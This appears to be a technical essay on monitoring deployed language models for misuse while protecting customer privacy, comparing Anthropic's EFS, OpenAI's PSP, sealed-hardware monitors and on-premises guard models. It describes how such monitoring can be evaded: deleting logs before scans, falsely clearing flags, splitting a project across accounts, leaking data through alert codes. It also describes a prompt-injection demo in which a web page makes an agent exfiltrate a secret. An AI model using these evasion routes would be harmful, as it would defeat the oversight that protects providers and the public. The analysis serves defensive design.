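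Differential privacy protects what these systems publish, but they still have to process the original conversations. Running Urania on a month's traffic requires keeping that traffic until the analysis runs, which ZDR forbids. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that processes the data in sealed hardware so that the operator cannot inspect it.

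### What aggregates cannot show about one customer

Urania's privacy guarantee covers individual conversations and weakens for groups of them. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, one conversation can change the probability of any given summary by a factor of at most about 2.7, but ten together can change it by a factor of up to about 22,000. An insurer with thousands of conversations therefore gets almost no protection as a company. If its claims letters form their own cluster, the summary could describe its business.

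The provider could instead apply differential privacy to each customer's entire traffic. The published result would then look almost the same with or without the insurer's traffic, so the provider could not use it to tell whether the insurer's adapter was misbehaving. Clio's aggregate mode has a similar limit by policy. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, this mode never analyses a specific customer's behaviour.

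For monitoring, the provider would do better to produce separate statistics for each adapter and protect the individual conversations within it. With ε at 1, the noise typically changes a simple count of flagged conversations by one or two. The provider would easily notice the insurer's weekly fraud flags rising from 2 to 60. But a single severe request would only raise a count from 0 to 1, which the provider could not distinguish from noise.

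## Can the customer hold the logs while the provider's software checks them?

A provider can learn little about a single serious incident from samples and statistics, and they give it no history to search afterward. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) won't let the provider keep that history. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a compromise in which the customer stores the history, and the provider's software scans it and reports the kind of problem it found without quoting the text. Both companies presented this as a safeguard for their most capable models, and neither mentioned fine-tuned models in its announcement.

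### The 30-day rule and what replaced it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring every prompt and response for its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to be stored for 30 days. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, while only approved partners can use Mythos. The rule also applies to later models of similar capability, and by 9 November Anthropic had added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

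The rule made little difference to business customers on default terms, whose traffic Anthropic already kept for up to 30 days, but it mattered to customers with ZDR. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) told them to turn storage on for the workspaces where they wanted the new models, and let them keep ZDR in the others. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If Anthropic's software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

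In a document quoted in Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also called the rule a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

The GDPR requires a company to justify storing data but does not ban storage, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is too sweeping when it reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. Anthropic's more convincing account of the complaints is that many customers would have had to tell all their clients that another company held the clients' data, and then amend the contracts. Some customers also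 work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and their own staff are already cleared to see it.

Customers who used the models through a cloud company also had to work out who would receive their data. On Amazon Bedrock, the relevant setting was called "provider_data_share". AWS withdrew both models on 12 June, three days after launch, at the request of Anthropic, which cited a US export control directive. The withdrawal did not reset the setting, so InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had enabled it for a whole account to restore the default. Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock, and by November AWS was promising that it would hold the stored content itself and not share it with model developers.

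Customers had less protection on Google Cloud, whose August terms required anyone using Fable 5 to share prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Customers could not encrypt these logs with their own keys. According to Anthropic's page, retained data stays in Google's cloud, which is hard to reconcile with the required sharing unless Anthropic's systems read the data there.

Anthropic's fear about competitors came true in a little over ten weeks, when OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. OpenAI pointed out that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explicitly compared the two companies.

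On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), together with Fable 5.1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company had consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators classify as globally systemically important. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use the new models with ZDR. Others still had to accept 30-day storage.

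Anthropic offers this temporary ZDR only for a customer's internal business applications and may change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. On Bedrock, it ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will store all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November, which gives eligible Bedrock customers a little over five weeks to set it up before then.

CX Today's headline is therefore only partly right. Anthropic dropped the requirement to store the data with Anthropic or the cloud company, but customers who use EFS must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses in their own accounts.

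### A request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Suppose a bank uses Fable 5.2 through the Claude Platform, Anthropic's own service, and has switched on EFS. When an analyst sends a request:

1. Anthropic's live classifiers check the exchange, as they would under ordinary ZDR.
2. The service writes an encrypted record to the bank's own cloud storage and deletes its temporary copy.
3. From time to time, monitoring software decrypts recent records and looks for patterns across them.
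4. If it finds one, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or responses.
5. The bank's security team investigates and tells Anthropic what it found.

The storage can be an Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage account. Support for Microsoft Foundry is planned but not yet available. The bank holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and keeps the audit log. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the bank for storage, reading, writing and key operations.

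Those bills should be small. If the bank sends a million requests a month with 20,000 tokens each, and a token takes about four bytes, the month's logs take up 80 gigabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte, storing them costs $1.60. Long agent transcripts and repeated scans would raise the bill, but the estimate supports the claim by Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, that the cost is immaterial.

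The records hold prompts, responses and the model's reasoning. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), they are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. The bank can delete the files, block access to them and see who opened them, but it cannot easily check what Anthropic recorded. Anthropic may use this format because the records include reasoning that it does not always show to customers.

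Turow told Metz that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, would perform "occasional 15-minute scans". He may have meant that each scan takes 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic, and "occasional" is too vague for a customer to know how long misuse could continue before the next scan. According to Pogorelec, the cloud company operates the software on Bedrock and Google Cloud, and all the data stays in that company's environment. It is less clear who operates it for the bank in this example, which uses Anthropic's own platform.

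A Safety Case contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The bank can fetch it from its storage or through an API and pass it to its security team's existing alert software. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes a team on the Claude Platform reviewing the transcripts and responding within seven calendar days. Neither Exame nor Abdullahi explains how the team reads a transcript stored in a format it cannot open directly. Anthropic may supply a tool for flagged transcripts, or the bank may need a readable log of its own.

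In September, Anthropic emphasised that flags would go directly to customers. By November, Turow said that Anthropic would also get an alert, but not access to the related data. An alert that reached only the customer would be useless if the customer were misusing the model.

On the Claude Platform, EFS applies to requests through the Messages API, the main interface for sending text to a model. Abdullahi lists several exclusions, including uploaded files, batch results, code-execution containers and the session data of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent for the customer. The last exclusion is important because EFS exists largely because of agents that work across many sessions. A hospital also cannot use EFS in a workspace that uses Anthropic's HIPAA mode.

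### Private Safety Processing and Private Retention

OpenAI offers two arrangements under the name Private Safety Processing (PSP). In the first, ZDR with PSP, the customer must set up storage it controls and meet further technical requirements. In the second, Private Retention with PSP (formerly "Eyes Off"), OpenAI stores the content in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs on its own infrastructure.

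The signals work the same way in both arrangements. OpenAI's software examines related interactions together. When it detects a risk, the customer receives a full alert and OpenAI receives only the category and severity. If there were ten categories and four severity levels, there would be only 40 possible signals, far too few to convey an analyst's question. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals chooses what evidence to send. The usual exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies in both arrangements.

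In August, OpenAI described storage on its own infrastructure as an option for customers and said that customers would control the keys. Under the November terms, however, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR or modified abuse monitoring for a particular customer, with advance written notice, and keep that customer's content under Private Retention instead. The terms require no particular reason for this, whereas OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only to investigate or prevent severe risk activity. They also don't specify who holds the keys, and they refer customers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper.

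A customer that OpenAI moves to Private Retention could lose some endpoints and storage regions as well as custody of its data. Private Retention covers only three endpoints, including Chat Completions and Responses, while ZDR also covers embeddings, speech and some image generation. OpenAI accepts Private Retention as a basis for storing content in Europe, but for the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and several other regions it lists only ZDR and modified abuse monitoring. A Japanese insurer moved to Private Retention might therefore have to give up storing its content in Japan.

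The Next Web notes that PSP does not extend to individual ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR in the first place.

| | Anthropic, EFS | OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Presumably the customer | Customer, according to the August preview |
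| What reads it | Anthropic's software | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's software |
| Where that software runs | With the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud | Not stated in the announcement or terms | Not stated in the announcement or terms |
| How long the history lasts | 30 days stored; scanning window not stated | Not stated in the announcement or terms | Probably up to 30 days, as for other abuse logs |
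| What the customer receives | Safety Case with transcript numbers | Full alert | Full alert |
| What the provider receives | Alert and metadata, then the customer's report | Category and severity | Category and severity |
| Who may read flagged text | Customer's staff | Customer's staff | Customer's staff; OpenAI's only if the law requires it |
| Who can suspend access | Anthropic, or the cloud company on its platform | OpenAI | OpenAI |
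| How the customer disputes a flag | Through its report on the case | Sends evidence it selects | Sends evidence it selects |

### Who can read the stored content?

Anthropic claimed that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", but EFS leaves the bank with a month of its analysts' prompts in one place. Under ordinary ZDR, the provider discards each exchange, and no archive exists unless the customer makes one. A careless administrator could expose the stored prompts, and someone suing the bank could ask a court to order the bank to preserve them, as the New York Times did with OpenAI's logs.

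The encryption protects the stored files from anyone without permission to use the key. But ordinary monitoring software has to decrypt the text before it can look for signs of a cyberattack. A bank that holds the key can withdraw the software's permission to use it. The bank's audit log should record each time the software used the key, but it can't record what the software did with the text afterward.

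OpenAI argued in August that its staff could not access customers' content because they had no copy of the keys. This is true of the stored files, but someone who controls software that is allowed to decrypt them could change it to save the text elsewhere, without needing a copy of the key. To claim that it cannot see the content itself, OpenAI would also have to show that nobody there can make such a change unnoticed.

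The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's claim that its staff don't review content, which describes how Anthropic runs the system and which a customer has to take on trust. Customers on Bedrock and Google Cloud have slightly better protection, because Anthropic writes the software but another company operates it. An Anthropic employee who wanted to read a bank's prompts would need the cloud company to run altered software. But the bank would still have to trust the cloud company, and neither company has explained how a customer could check which version is running.

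Every customer already trusts the provider's software with readable text, because the model needs it to answer a prompt. Under EFS and PSP, software reads the same text again to protect both the customer and the provider. The extra risk comes from how long the text remains available. An intruder who broke into the provider's systems for one afternoon could read that afternoon's traffic under ZDR, but up to 30 days of traffic under EFS or PSP if they gained control of the monitoring software.

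Under Private Retention, OpenAI excludes the content from human review "unless required by applicable law". If only the customer could unlock the content, OpenAI would need the customer's help to comply with such a law. The exception therefore suggests that OpenAI either would ask for that help or has another way to make the content readable.

OpenAI is also testing a system called private inference, according to Metz. The system would offer a stronger guarantee by hiding prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its technology processes them. It would probably depend on sealed hardware, which would also let customers check what software is running.

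### Why 30 days?

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. It said only that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". Anthropic also did not publish the length of the rolling window its software examines, so each scan might compare all 30 days of records or only the last few.

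The most likely explanation for the 30-day figure is convention. Anthropic and OpenAI both used 30 days as a limit in their ordinary terms, so customers' lawyers were probably used to it. Anthropic uses the figure inconsistently, describing it as a minimum on one page and as the point of automatic deletion on another. AWS treats it as a maximum.

The right length depends on how long real misuse lasts. In the earlier example, a provider that added up the suspicion scores of 36 harmful requests caught the project about 46% of the time, with a 0.1% false positive rate. Suppose those requests are spread evenly over 90 days. Under the same assumptions, the chance that any one window reveals the project is:

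| Length of window | Harmful requests in it | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | About 3 | 1% |
| 30 days | 12 | 9% |
| 60 days | 24 | 26% |
| 90 days | 36 | 46% |

A 30-day window can also be too long. If the whole project takes a week, the other three weeks of harmless requests can hide it unless the software picks out the suspicious requests.

Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many of the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse its software would have detected with 7, 14, 30 or 60 days of history. The September threat report describes one case, in which criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. A 30-day window would have covered all of that activity, and a seven-day window about a third of it. One case cannot justify storing every customer's traffic for a month, but it shows that a window of a few days could be too short.

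A shorter window would also protect customers, because a company that keeps seven days of records has less to lose in a breach than one that keeps 30. EFS moved the storage to the customer, so Anthropic bears less of that risk and has less reason to keep the window short.

### Customers as reviewers of their own alerts

Letting the customer investigate works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's stolen credentials, or an agent has started breaking into systems, the bank wants to stop it as much as Anthropic does. The bank also knows which employee or program sent the requests. Large companies already watch for misconduct by their own staff, and Anthropic says these companies wanted help extending that monitoring to agents.

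A slow response could still be a problem. If the monitoring software flagged the three-week credential thief on the third day and the customer took the full seven days to respond, the thief would have had ten days. The live classifiers might block some requests before then, and Anthropic could act on its own alert, but it would have to act without reading anything.

The workload depends on how often the software flags harmless sessions, and neither company's announcement gives a false positive rate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle false positives. Suppose the bank's staff and agents run 50,000 sessions a month. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the bank has 50 false cases to clear. At half an hour each and $50 an hour, that costs $1,250, which is hundreds of times the storage bill estimated above.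 At a 1% rate, clearing them would take 250 hours a month, more than one full-time employee can work. A small firm with no security team could struggle to clear even 50 cases.

The arrangement is weakest when the customer, or the person who handles its alerts, is responsible for the misuse. A fraudulent company could report that every Safety Case was a false alarm. Anthropic has no transcripts to check this against, and it cannot learn much from the pattern of reports because honest customers would also report mostly false alarms. In the earlier example of a million requests, only about 8% of flags were correct. At that rate, there is about a 19% chance that an honest customer's next 20 flags would all be false alarms, and a customer with no misuse would truthfully report every case as one.

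Both companies partly address this problem. They offer these arrangements only to eligible customers, which should exclude many fraudulent firms. Their live classifiers still block harmful requests, whatever the customer reports. Each company also receives its own signal and can suspend an account without the customer's agreement. Anthropic can end the temporary ZDR arrangement if it suspects misuse. On Bedrock, AWS may ask a customer to explain a possible violation and suspend access if the customer does not respond.

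These answers leave the provider with a difficult choice when a customer disputes a severe flag. Believing the customer may let a dangerous project continue, but suspending the account may cut off a security company whose ordinary work looks like hacking. Neither company's announcement states how many flags would lead to suspension, or whether a customer that refuses to share a transcript would lose access.

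A dishonest customer also controls the storage, so it could delete a day's records before the next scan or withdraw the software's permission to use the key. The provider could detect this by keeping a count of requests and a hash of each record, then comparing them with the scanned records. Neither announcement says whether the companies do this.

### What this means for fine-tuned models

Anthropic's 30-day rule applies only to Fable and Mythos models, and all other Claude models keep their existing terms. The September entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* covers the prices, features and platforms of Fable 5.1 but doesn't mention fine-tuning. This suggests that customers cannot fine-tune these models, though Anthropic doesn't say so in the release notes or on the page listing the rule. A customer that fine-tunes another Claude model through Bedrock would fall outside the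 rule and would not have to use EFS.

It is unclear whether such a customer could choose to use EFS. Exame describes coverage in terms of workspace and interface, so requests to older Claude models may qualify if they go through a workspace with EFS switched on. But that description is of the Claude Platform, and businesses fine-tune Claude on Bedrock.

OpenAI also sets its rules by endpoint. Both endpoints that serve fine-tuned models are eligible for ZDR and Private Retention, so PSP may cover these models, though OpenAI does not confirm this in its terms. Whether it does will matter less after OpenAI's shutdowns in January 2027. PSP is part of OpenAI's own API, so it would not cover an OpenAI model that a customer fine-tunes in Microsoft's Foundry, where Microsoft does the monitoring.

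The design would suit fine-tuned models well. The hospital poisons unit, for example, needs a threshold adjusted to toxicology, and the provider usually has no realistic examples to set it with. A log in the hospital's own account would contain those examples. Software could score a month of ordinary requests there and send back only the threshold. A typical small adapter gets 2,800 requests a month, so a loose threshold that flags 5% of them should flag about 140, which is enough to set it well. A strict threshold that flags 0.1% should flag only about three, so setting it would take several months of requests. Anthropic promises not to use EFS data to train classifiers, and a strict customer might think that adjusting a threshold comes close to training, so the provider should ask the customer first.

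A customer-held log would also help when a monitor fails. If a new adapter breaks the activation probe in January and the provider notices in March, the provider can use a text guard to recheck only the last 30 days of traffic. The records from the first weeks after deployment, when a new fault would have begun, would be gone. The customer controls its own storage, so it could keep a new adapter's records for longer.

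Fine-tuned models can repeat training records in their responses, which gives customer-held storage a clear advantage. If the poisons unit's model repeats an old patient's name, the stored copy of that response stays with the hospital, which already has the patient's file, rather than going to OpenAI as it would under Private Retention.

Customer-held logs are harder to arrange for resellers. A software company that sells one fine-tuned model to 200 clinics could keep all their logs in its own account, but some clinics forbid it to store their notes. It could instead use a separate storage account for each clinic, which would mean 200 sets of keys and 200 places for alerts to arrive. The monitoring software would then need permission from several clinics to detect someone misusing the model through more than one of them. Anthropic says it is working to support products that serve eligible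 customers, and it already lets certain products offer temporary ZDR to their own business customers under agreed terms. It has not explained whose storage would hold the logs or who would have to answer each Safety Case.

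## Can monitoring run in sealed hardware or on the customer's own premises?

Even when a customer holds its own logs, it has to trust the provider's monitoring software not to copy the text it decrypts. Sealed hardware can let the customer check which software is running before sending anything. The customer could instead run both the model and the monitor on its own machines, but then the provider has to trust the customer to keep the monitor on.

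### A request inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read. The hardware can also issue a signed report containing a hash of the software it loaded, a process called remote attestation. The hash is called a measurement, and changing one line of code changes it.

If the hospital poisons unit used a fine-tuned model in a TEE, a request would go like this:

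1. The provider loads the serving software, the base model and a monitor into a TEE that covers both the processor and the GPU.
2. The hospital's software asks for an attestation report. The report includes the measurement and a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
3. The hospital checks the signature, which traces back to the chip maker, and compares the measurement with the version it has approved. If both are correct, it uses the public key to send the TEE the key that unlocks its data.
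4. The TEE decrypts the doctor's question, generates a response with the hospital's adapter and runs the monitor on both texts.
5. The doctor receives the response in encrypted form, and the provider receives only a safety signal. The TEE then deletes the text.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out most of this design but doesn't cover safety monitors. One of its principles is that software in the TEE may use the customer's data only as inference requires. A monitor that reports to the provider breaks this principle, so the hospital should examine the monitor's output more closely than anything else in the system.

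The hospital can seal its adapter in the same way, by encrypting it and releasing the key only to the TEE. The provider then can't read the adapter, which might repeat patient records, but can still run its stored test prompts inside the TEE and receive the scores. For full protection, the hospital would also have to train the adapter in a TEE or on its own machines.

A sealed monitor can also keep a history of conversations. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues built CORDE (*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, 2026), which stores encrypted conversations outside the TEE and releases their key only to a TEE running the expected software. A monitor with access to such a store could look for patterns across sessions, as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing do, and the customer could check which program was reading the history.

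### What the customer still has to trust

The customer has to trust the chip maker, because anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could forge a report. The customer also has to trust the hardware to withstand attack. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that defeated Intel and AMD TEEs on machines they had direct access to. Both companies replied that these products aren't meant to prevent physical attacks. When the model runs in the provider's data centre, the customer is therefore not fully protected against the provider's own staff. Hosting the machines with an independent cloud company would reduce this risk.

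A correct measurement shows only that the expected code is running. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), it does not show whether the code is harmless unless the measurement matches audited source code. If the provider has made the build process reproducible, the hospital could compile the published source and compare the result with the measurement, or pay a specialist to do so.

The measurement may also leave out the monitor. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the measured program is a general loader that can run many models. A provider could therefore replace the monitor's weights, threshold or policy without changing the measurement, unless the attestation report includes separate hashes for them. *KNOX* (2026), a design for AI agents, signs a policy together with the inputs that produced it so that nobody can later substitute a more permissive one.

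Attestation also doesn't make a monitor accurate. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a particular guard model checked a response. One of the guards used, an older open model called Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe cases in the paper's test, and about 41% of its flags were wrong.

Updates are harder to handle. A provider that discovers a new kind of misuse wants to change its monitor that day, but every change produces a new measurement for the customer to approve. If the hospital takes two weeks to review an update, it runs the old monitor in the meantime, but if it approves updates automatically, it's trusting the provider again. As a compromise, the provider can publish every version in a public log before using it, so that it can't quietly give one customer a special version. The hospital should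 also withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws so that the provider can't go back to them.

Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, discussed the challenges of these architectures in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The challenges he listed included software updates, trust boundaries, operational trade-offs, appeals and incidents. These are the points at which a person at the provider would normally look at the text.

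### How much an alert can reveal

If each alert gives one of 16 categories and one of 4 severities, there are 16 × 4 = 64 possible alerts, so one alert carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. That is enough to encode one character from a set of 26 lowercase letters, 26 capitals, 10 digits, a space and a full stop. A monitor altered to spell out text through its alerts could send a 12-character password in 12 alerts.

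An honest monitor reveals less, but the total still grows with every alert. If a model handles a million requests a month and 1,000 of them trigger alerts, the categories and severities reveal at most 6,000 bits. If the provider can also see which requests triggered the alerts, that reveals at most another 11,400 bits. The total is then at most about 2 kilobytes, or roughly a page of plain text.

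The monitor's rules matter more than the number of bits it sends out. Each rule is a question about the text, so a provider that could write new rules freely could ask whether a law firm's request mentions a particular merger and get the answer in one bit. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick one item out of a million. The customer should therefore approve the rules as well as the format of the alerts.

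A provider could limit the leakage by sending at most one alert per adapter per day, for the most serious case. With 64 possible alerts plus "no alert", a month of reports carries at most about 181 bits per adapter. But the provider might learn of an attack a day late and wouldn't know whether one request or forty had triggered the alert. Exempting the highest-severity alerts from the daily limit would address the worst delays.

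CORDE addresses the problem by logging every disclosure for the customer to inspect. Before any data leaves the TEE, the system records the exact content, the recipient and the reason. The records are consecutively numbered and signed, so the customer can tell if one is missing or altered. On 723 agent tasks, this raised the average completion time by 0.44%. CORDE doesn't limit how much information repeated safety signals can reveal in total, which Shiina and colleagues describe as an open issue. A provider could still hide information in signals that look normal. Shiina and colleagues assume it won't, because the records would remain available for later scrutiny.

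CORDE can also replace some human review. In a demonstration with made-up data, a web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The user found the secret in the log and reported the incident without repeating the secret. An investigating model inside the TEE then read the saved conversation, identified the web page as the cause and sent the provider a report that left the secret out. This would help with appeals, but a written report can reveal far more than an alert. A 600-character report can hold at least as much information as 600 of the 6-bit alerts.

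### Systems already in use

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a large deployed system that runs Gemini models for consumer features on sealed servers. Google uses AMD's TEE for ordinary processors and its own hardened design for its AI chips. The system discards user data when the session ends and, by default, lets none of it out. Google receives usage statistics only as anonymous totals.

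NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system and preparing a public summary. The review covered the system's "AI Safety Modules", so Google evidently checks at least some content inside the sealed environment. The review did not cover AMD's underlying platform.

Private AI Compute is only a partial model for monitoring business customers. A safety module might block a response, but the system hides users' network addresses and keeps their identities separate from their requests, so Google seems to have no way to trace repeated misuse to an account. At launch, Google's servers also checked one another against internal reference values, and outside experts couldn't inspect the attestation evidence, so a hospital could not rely on it for step 3 of the process above. Google promised outside inspection in a later release.

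The chat service from Tinfoil, a smaller company, comes closer to what a provider of fine-tuned models would need. According to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*, the company can see a violation flag and a conversation ID, but not prompts or responses. It also receives the time, token counts and network addresses of each request, which may reveal more about a customer than the flag does.

Providers can build such a system without designing their own chips. Cohere's *Security Model* describes an enterprise service designed to protect prompts and responses even from the company operating the infrastructure. *OpenPcc* (2026) is an open-source prototype with a similar purpose that runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

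### How much sealed hardware slows a model

In confidential mode, the machine must encrypt all data passing between the processor and the GPU, while calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. The overhead therefore depends on the hardware, software and load.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found a modest performance penalty on H100 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger one with two models on a single H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in low figures, but they also report the unfavorable results.

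| Benchmark | GPU | Loss of throughput | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% | Loss shrinks with larger batches and inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15% and 17% | Requests take 21% and 27% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | B200 | About 1–3% | Under 1% in the best single-GPU setup |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% | Mostly avoidable |

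Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the slower, confidential speed. The table shows them as percentages of the normal speed. With a 17% loss, a provider needs about 1.2 times as many GPUs for the same traffic.

Asad and Grunseid traced much of the difference between tuned and standard software to the instructions that the processor sends to the GPU. In confidential mode, each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer. Their test program sent about 181 instructions per generation step, and each step took 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it as a unit, the slowdown fell to 4%.

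A guard model that reads a long exchange and returns one word should run well on a single confidential GPU, because reading is mostly calculation. If the guard is split across several GPUs, they must encrypt the data they send each other while reading, and Asad and Grunseid found large slowdowns for long inputs with short outputs. A provider would do better to choose a guard that fits on one GPU.

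Neither Wang and colleagues nor Asad and Grunseid tested adapters. The B200 received encrypted data from the processor at about 10 gigabytes a second, so a 1.05-gigabyte adapter would load in about a tenth of a second, which is tolerable for an adapter that has been idle.

Small adapters could become expensive if each customer insisted on its own TEE. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the overhead on H200 GPUs is highest for small inputs and batches. The dedicated GPU, at about 53 cents per request in the earlier example, would cost much more than the overhead. Customers can share a TEE, but then the code has to isolate them from one another. CORDE gives each user a separate cache and uses a setting that stops one request from affecting the numerical results of others in the same batch.

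### Encrypted computation and proofs

Homomorphic encryption could in principle protect the text without trusted hardware, because it lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. But in 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed.

It would also normally leave the provider unable to read its own monitor's verdict, because the verdict would be encrypted and only the customer would hold the decryption key. A dishonest customer could then report that the monitor had found nothing.

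A small activation probe is a more realistic use. Its main calculation, w·h, takes about 4,096 multiplications for a single layer, which is feasible with existing encryption schemes. A customer running its own model could encrypt the activations h and send them to the provider, which would apply its secret weights w. The provider wouldn't learn the text and the customer wouldn't learn the probe's weights directly, but the provider would have to trust the customer to report the score honestly.

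Zero-knowledge proofs let a customer prove that it ran a stated calculation on particular data without revealing the data, but they are slow. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving that a guard model of that size had checked a million requests a month would take 250,000 GPU-hours each month, or $500,000 at $2 an hour. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to keep up with every request.

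Spot checks would be affordable. The customer could send the provider a hash of every exchange and its verdict, and the provider could then demand proofs for 100 chosen at random. Those proofs would take about 25 GPU-hours, or $50. If the customer had skipped the guard on 5% of the exchanges, there would be less than a 1% chance that the guard had checked all 100. The customer could still cheat by never sending the hashes of some exchanges.

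A TEE can instead sign a statement for every response. Jin and colleagues' system took about 98 milliseconds to produce each statement and 5 milliseconds to verify it. TEEs are therefore the practical choice for language models, though proofs can be used for small samples or very small monitors.

### A guard model on the customer's premises

A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own GPUs can keep every prompt on its own premises. The company that would otherwise host the model then supplies at most the model, the monitor or the rules.

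The customer can run an open guard model beside its adapter. OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. It takes a written policy and the text to be checked, then reasons about whether the text violates the policy. The poisons unit could therefore write a policy that allows questions about toxic doses but forbids advice on poisoning someone unnoticed.

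At about four bits per weight, the smaller version's weights take up 10 gigabytes and the larger version's take up 60. The smaller version should fit on a 16-gigabyte GPU and the larger on an 80-gigabyte one. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it and the smaller guard could fit together on a 48-gigabyte GPU.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. Open models also seem to vary a great deal in accuracy. Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 54%. The newer Gemma 4 26B-A4B had far higher recall in the earlier tests by Pramod and colleagues, but its false positive rate was too high for most providers. Neither result is much help in predicting how well these models would work on a hospital's traffic.

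The main advantage of monitoring on its own premises is that the hospital can test and adjust the monitoring itself. It can set the guard's threshold using months of real questions, have its toxicologists judge the doubtful cases, and train a probe on its own adapter.

### What the provider loses, and what it can recover

A provider can't directly tell whether a monitor on a customer's premises is switched on, or be sure that it uses the current rules. The provider also can't compare one customer's traffic with another's, so someone who spreads a harmful project over three customers' models might look harmless to all three.

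An attested monitor restores some of the proof. In Jin and colleagues' system, a wrapper program inside the TEE passes each response through the guard, then signs a hash of the request and response. The system detected every simulated change to the guard's code, the signed statement or the response. Running in the TEE added 25–38% to the time for each task. But the guard models ran on outside services, so the test doesn't show how much more time running them in the TEE would add. A confidential system also could not send its text to outside services.

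The signature can also cover the monitor's verdict. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) ties a verdict to the monitor that produced it and the output it checked. That monitor looks for leaks of sensitive data, but the same method would work for one that looks for misuse.

For routine reporting, the TEE could sign a weekly summary instead of every verdict. The hospital's summary might show that the monitor checked 700 requests under version 12 of the rules and flagged two. Numbering the summaries consecutively would reveal a missing week, and the version number would reveal out-of-date rules. With a guard that reads written policies, the provider could send new rules without retraining. Summaries would not be enough to compare customers. Customers could send encrypted records to a shared TEE, but each would have to trust it with its users' content.

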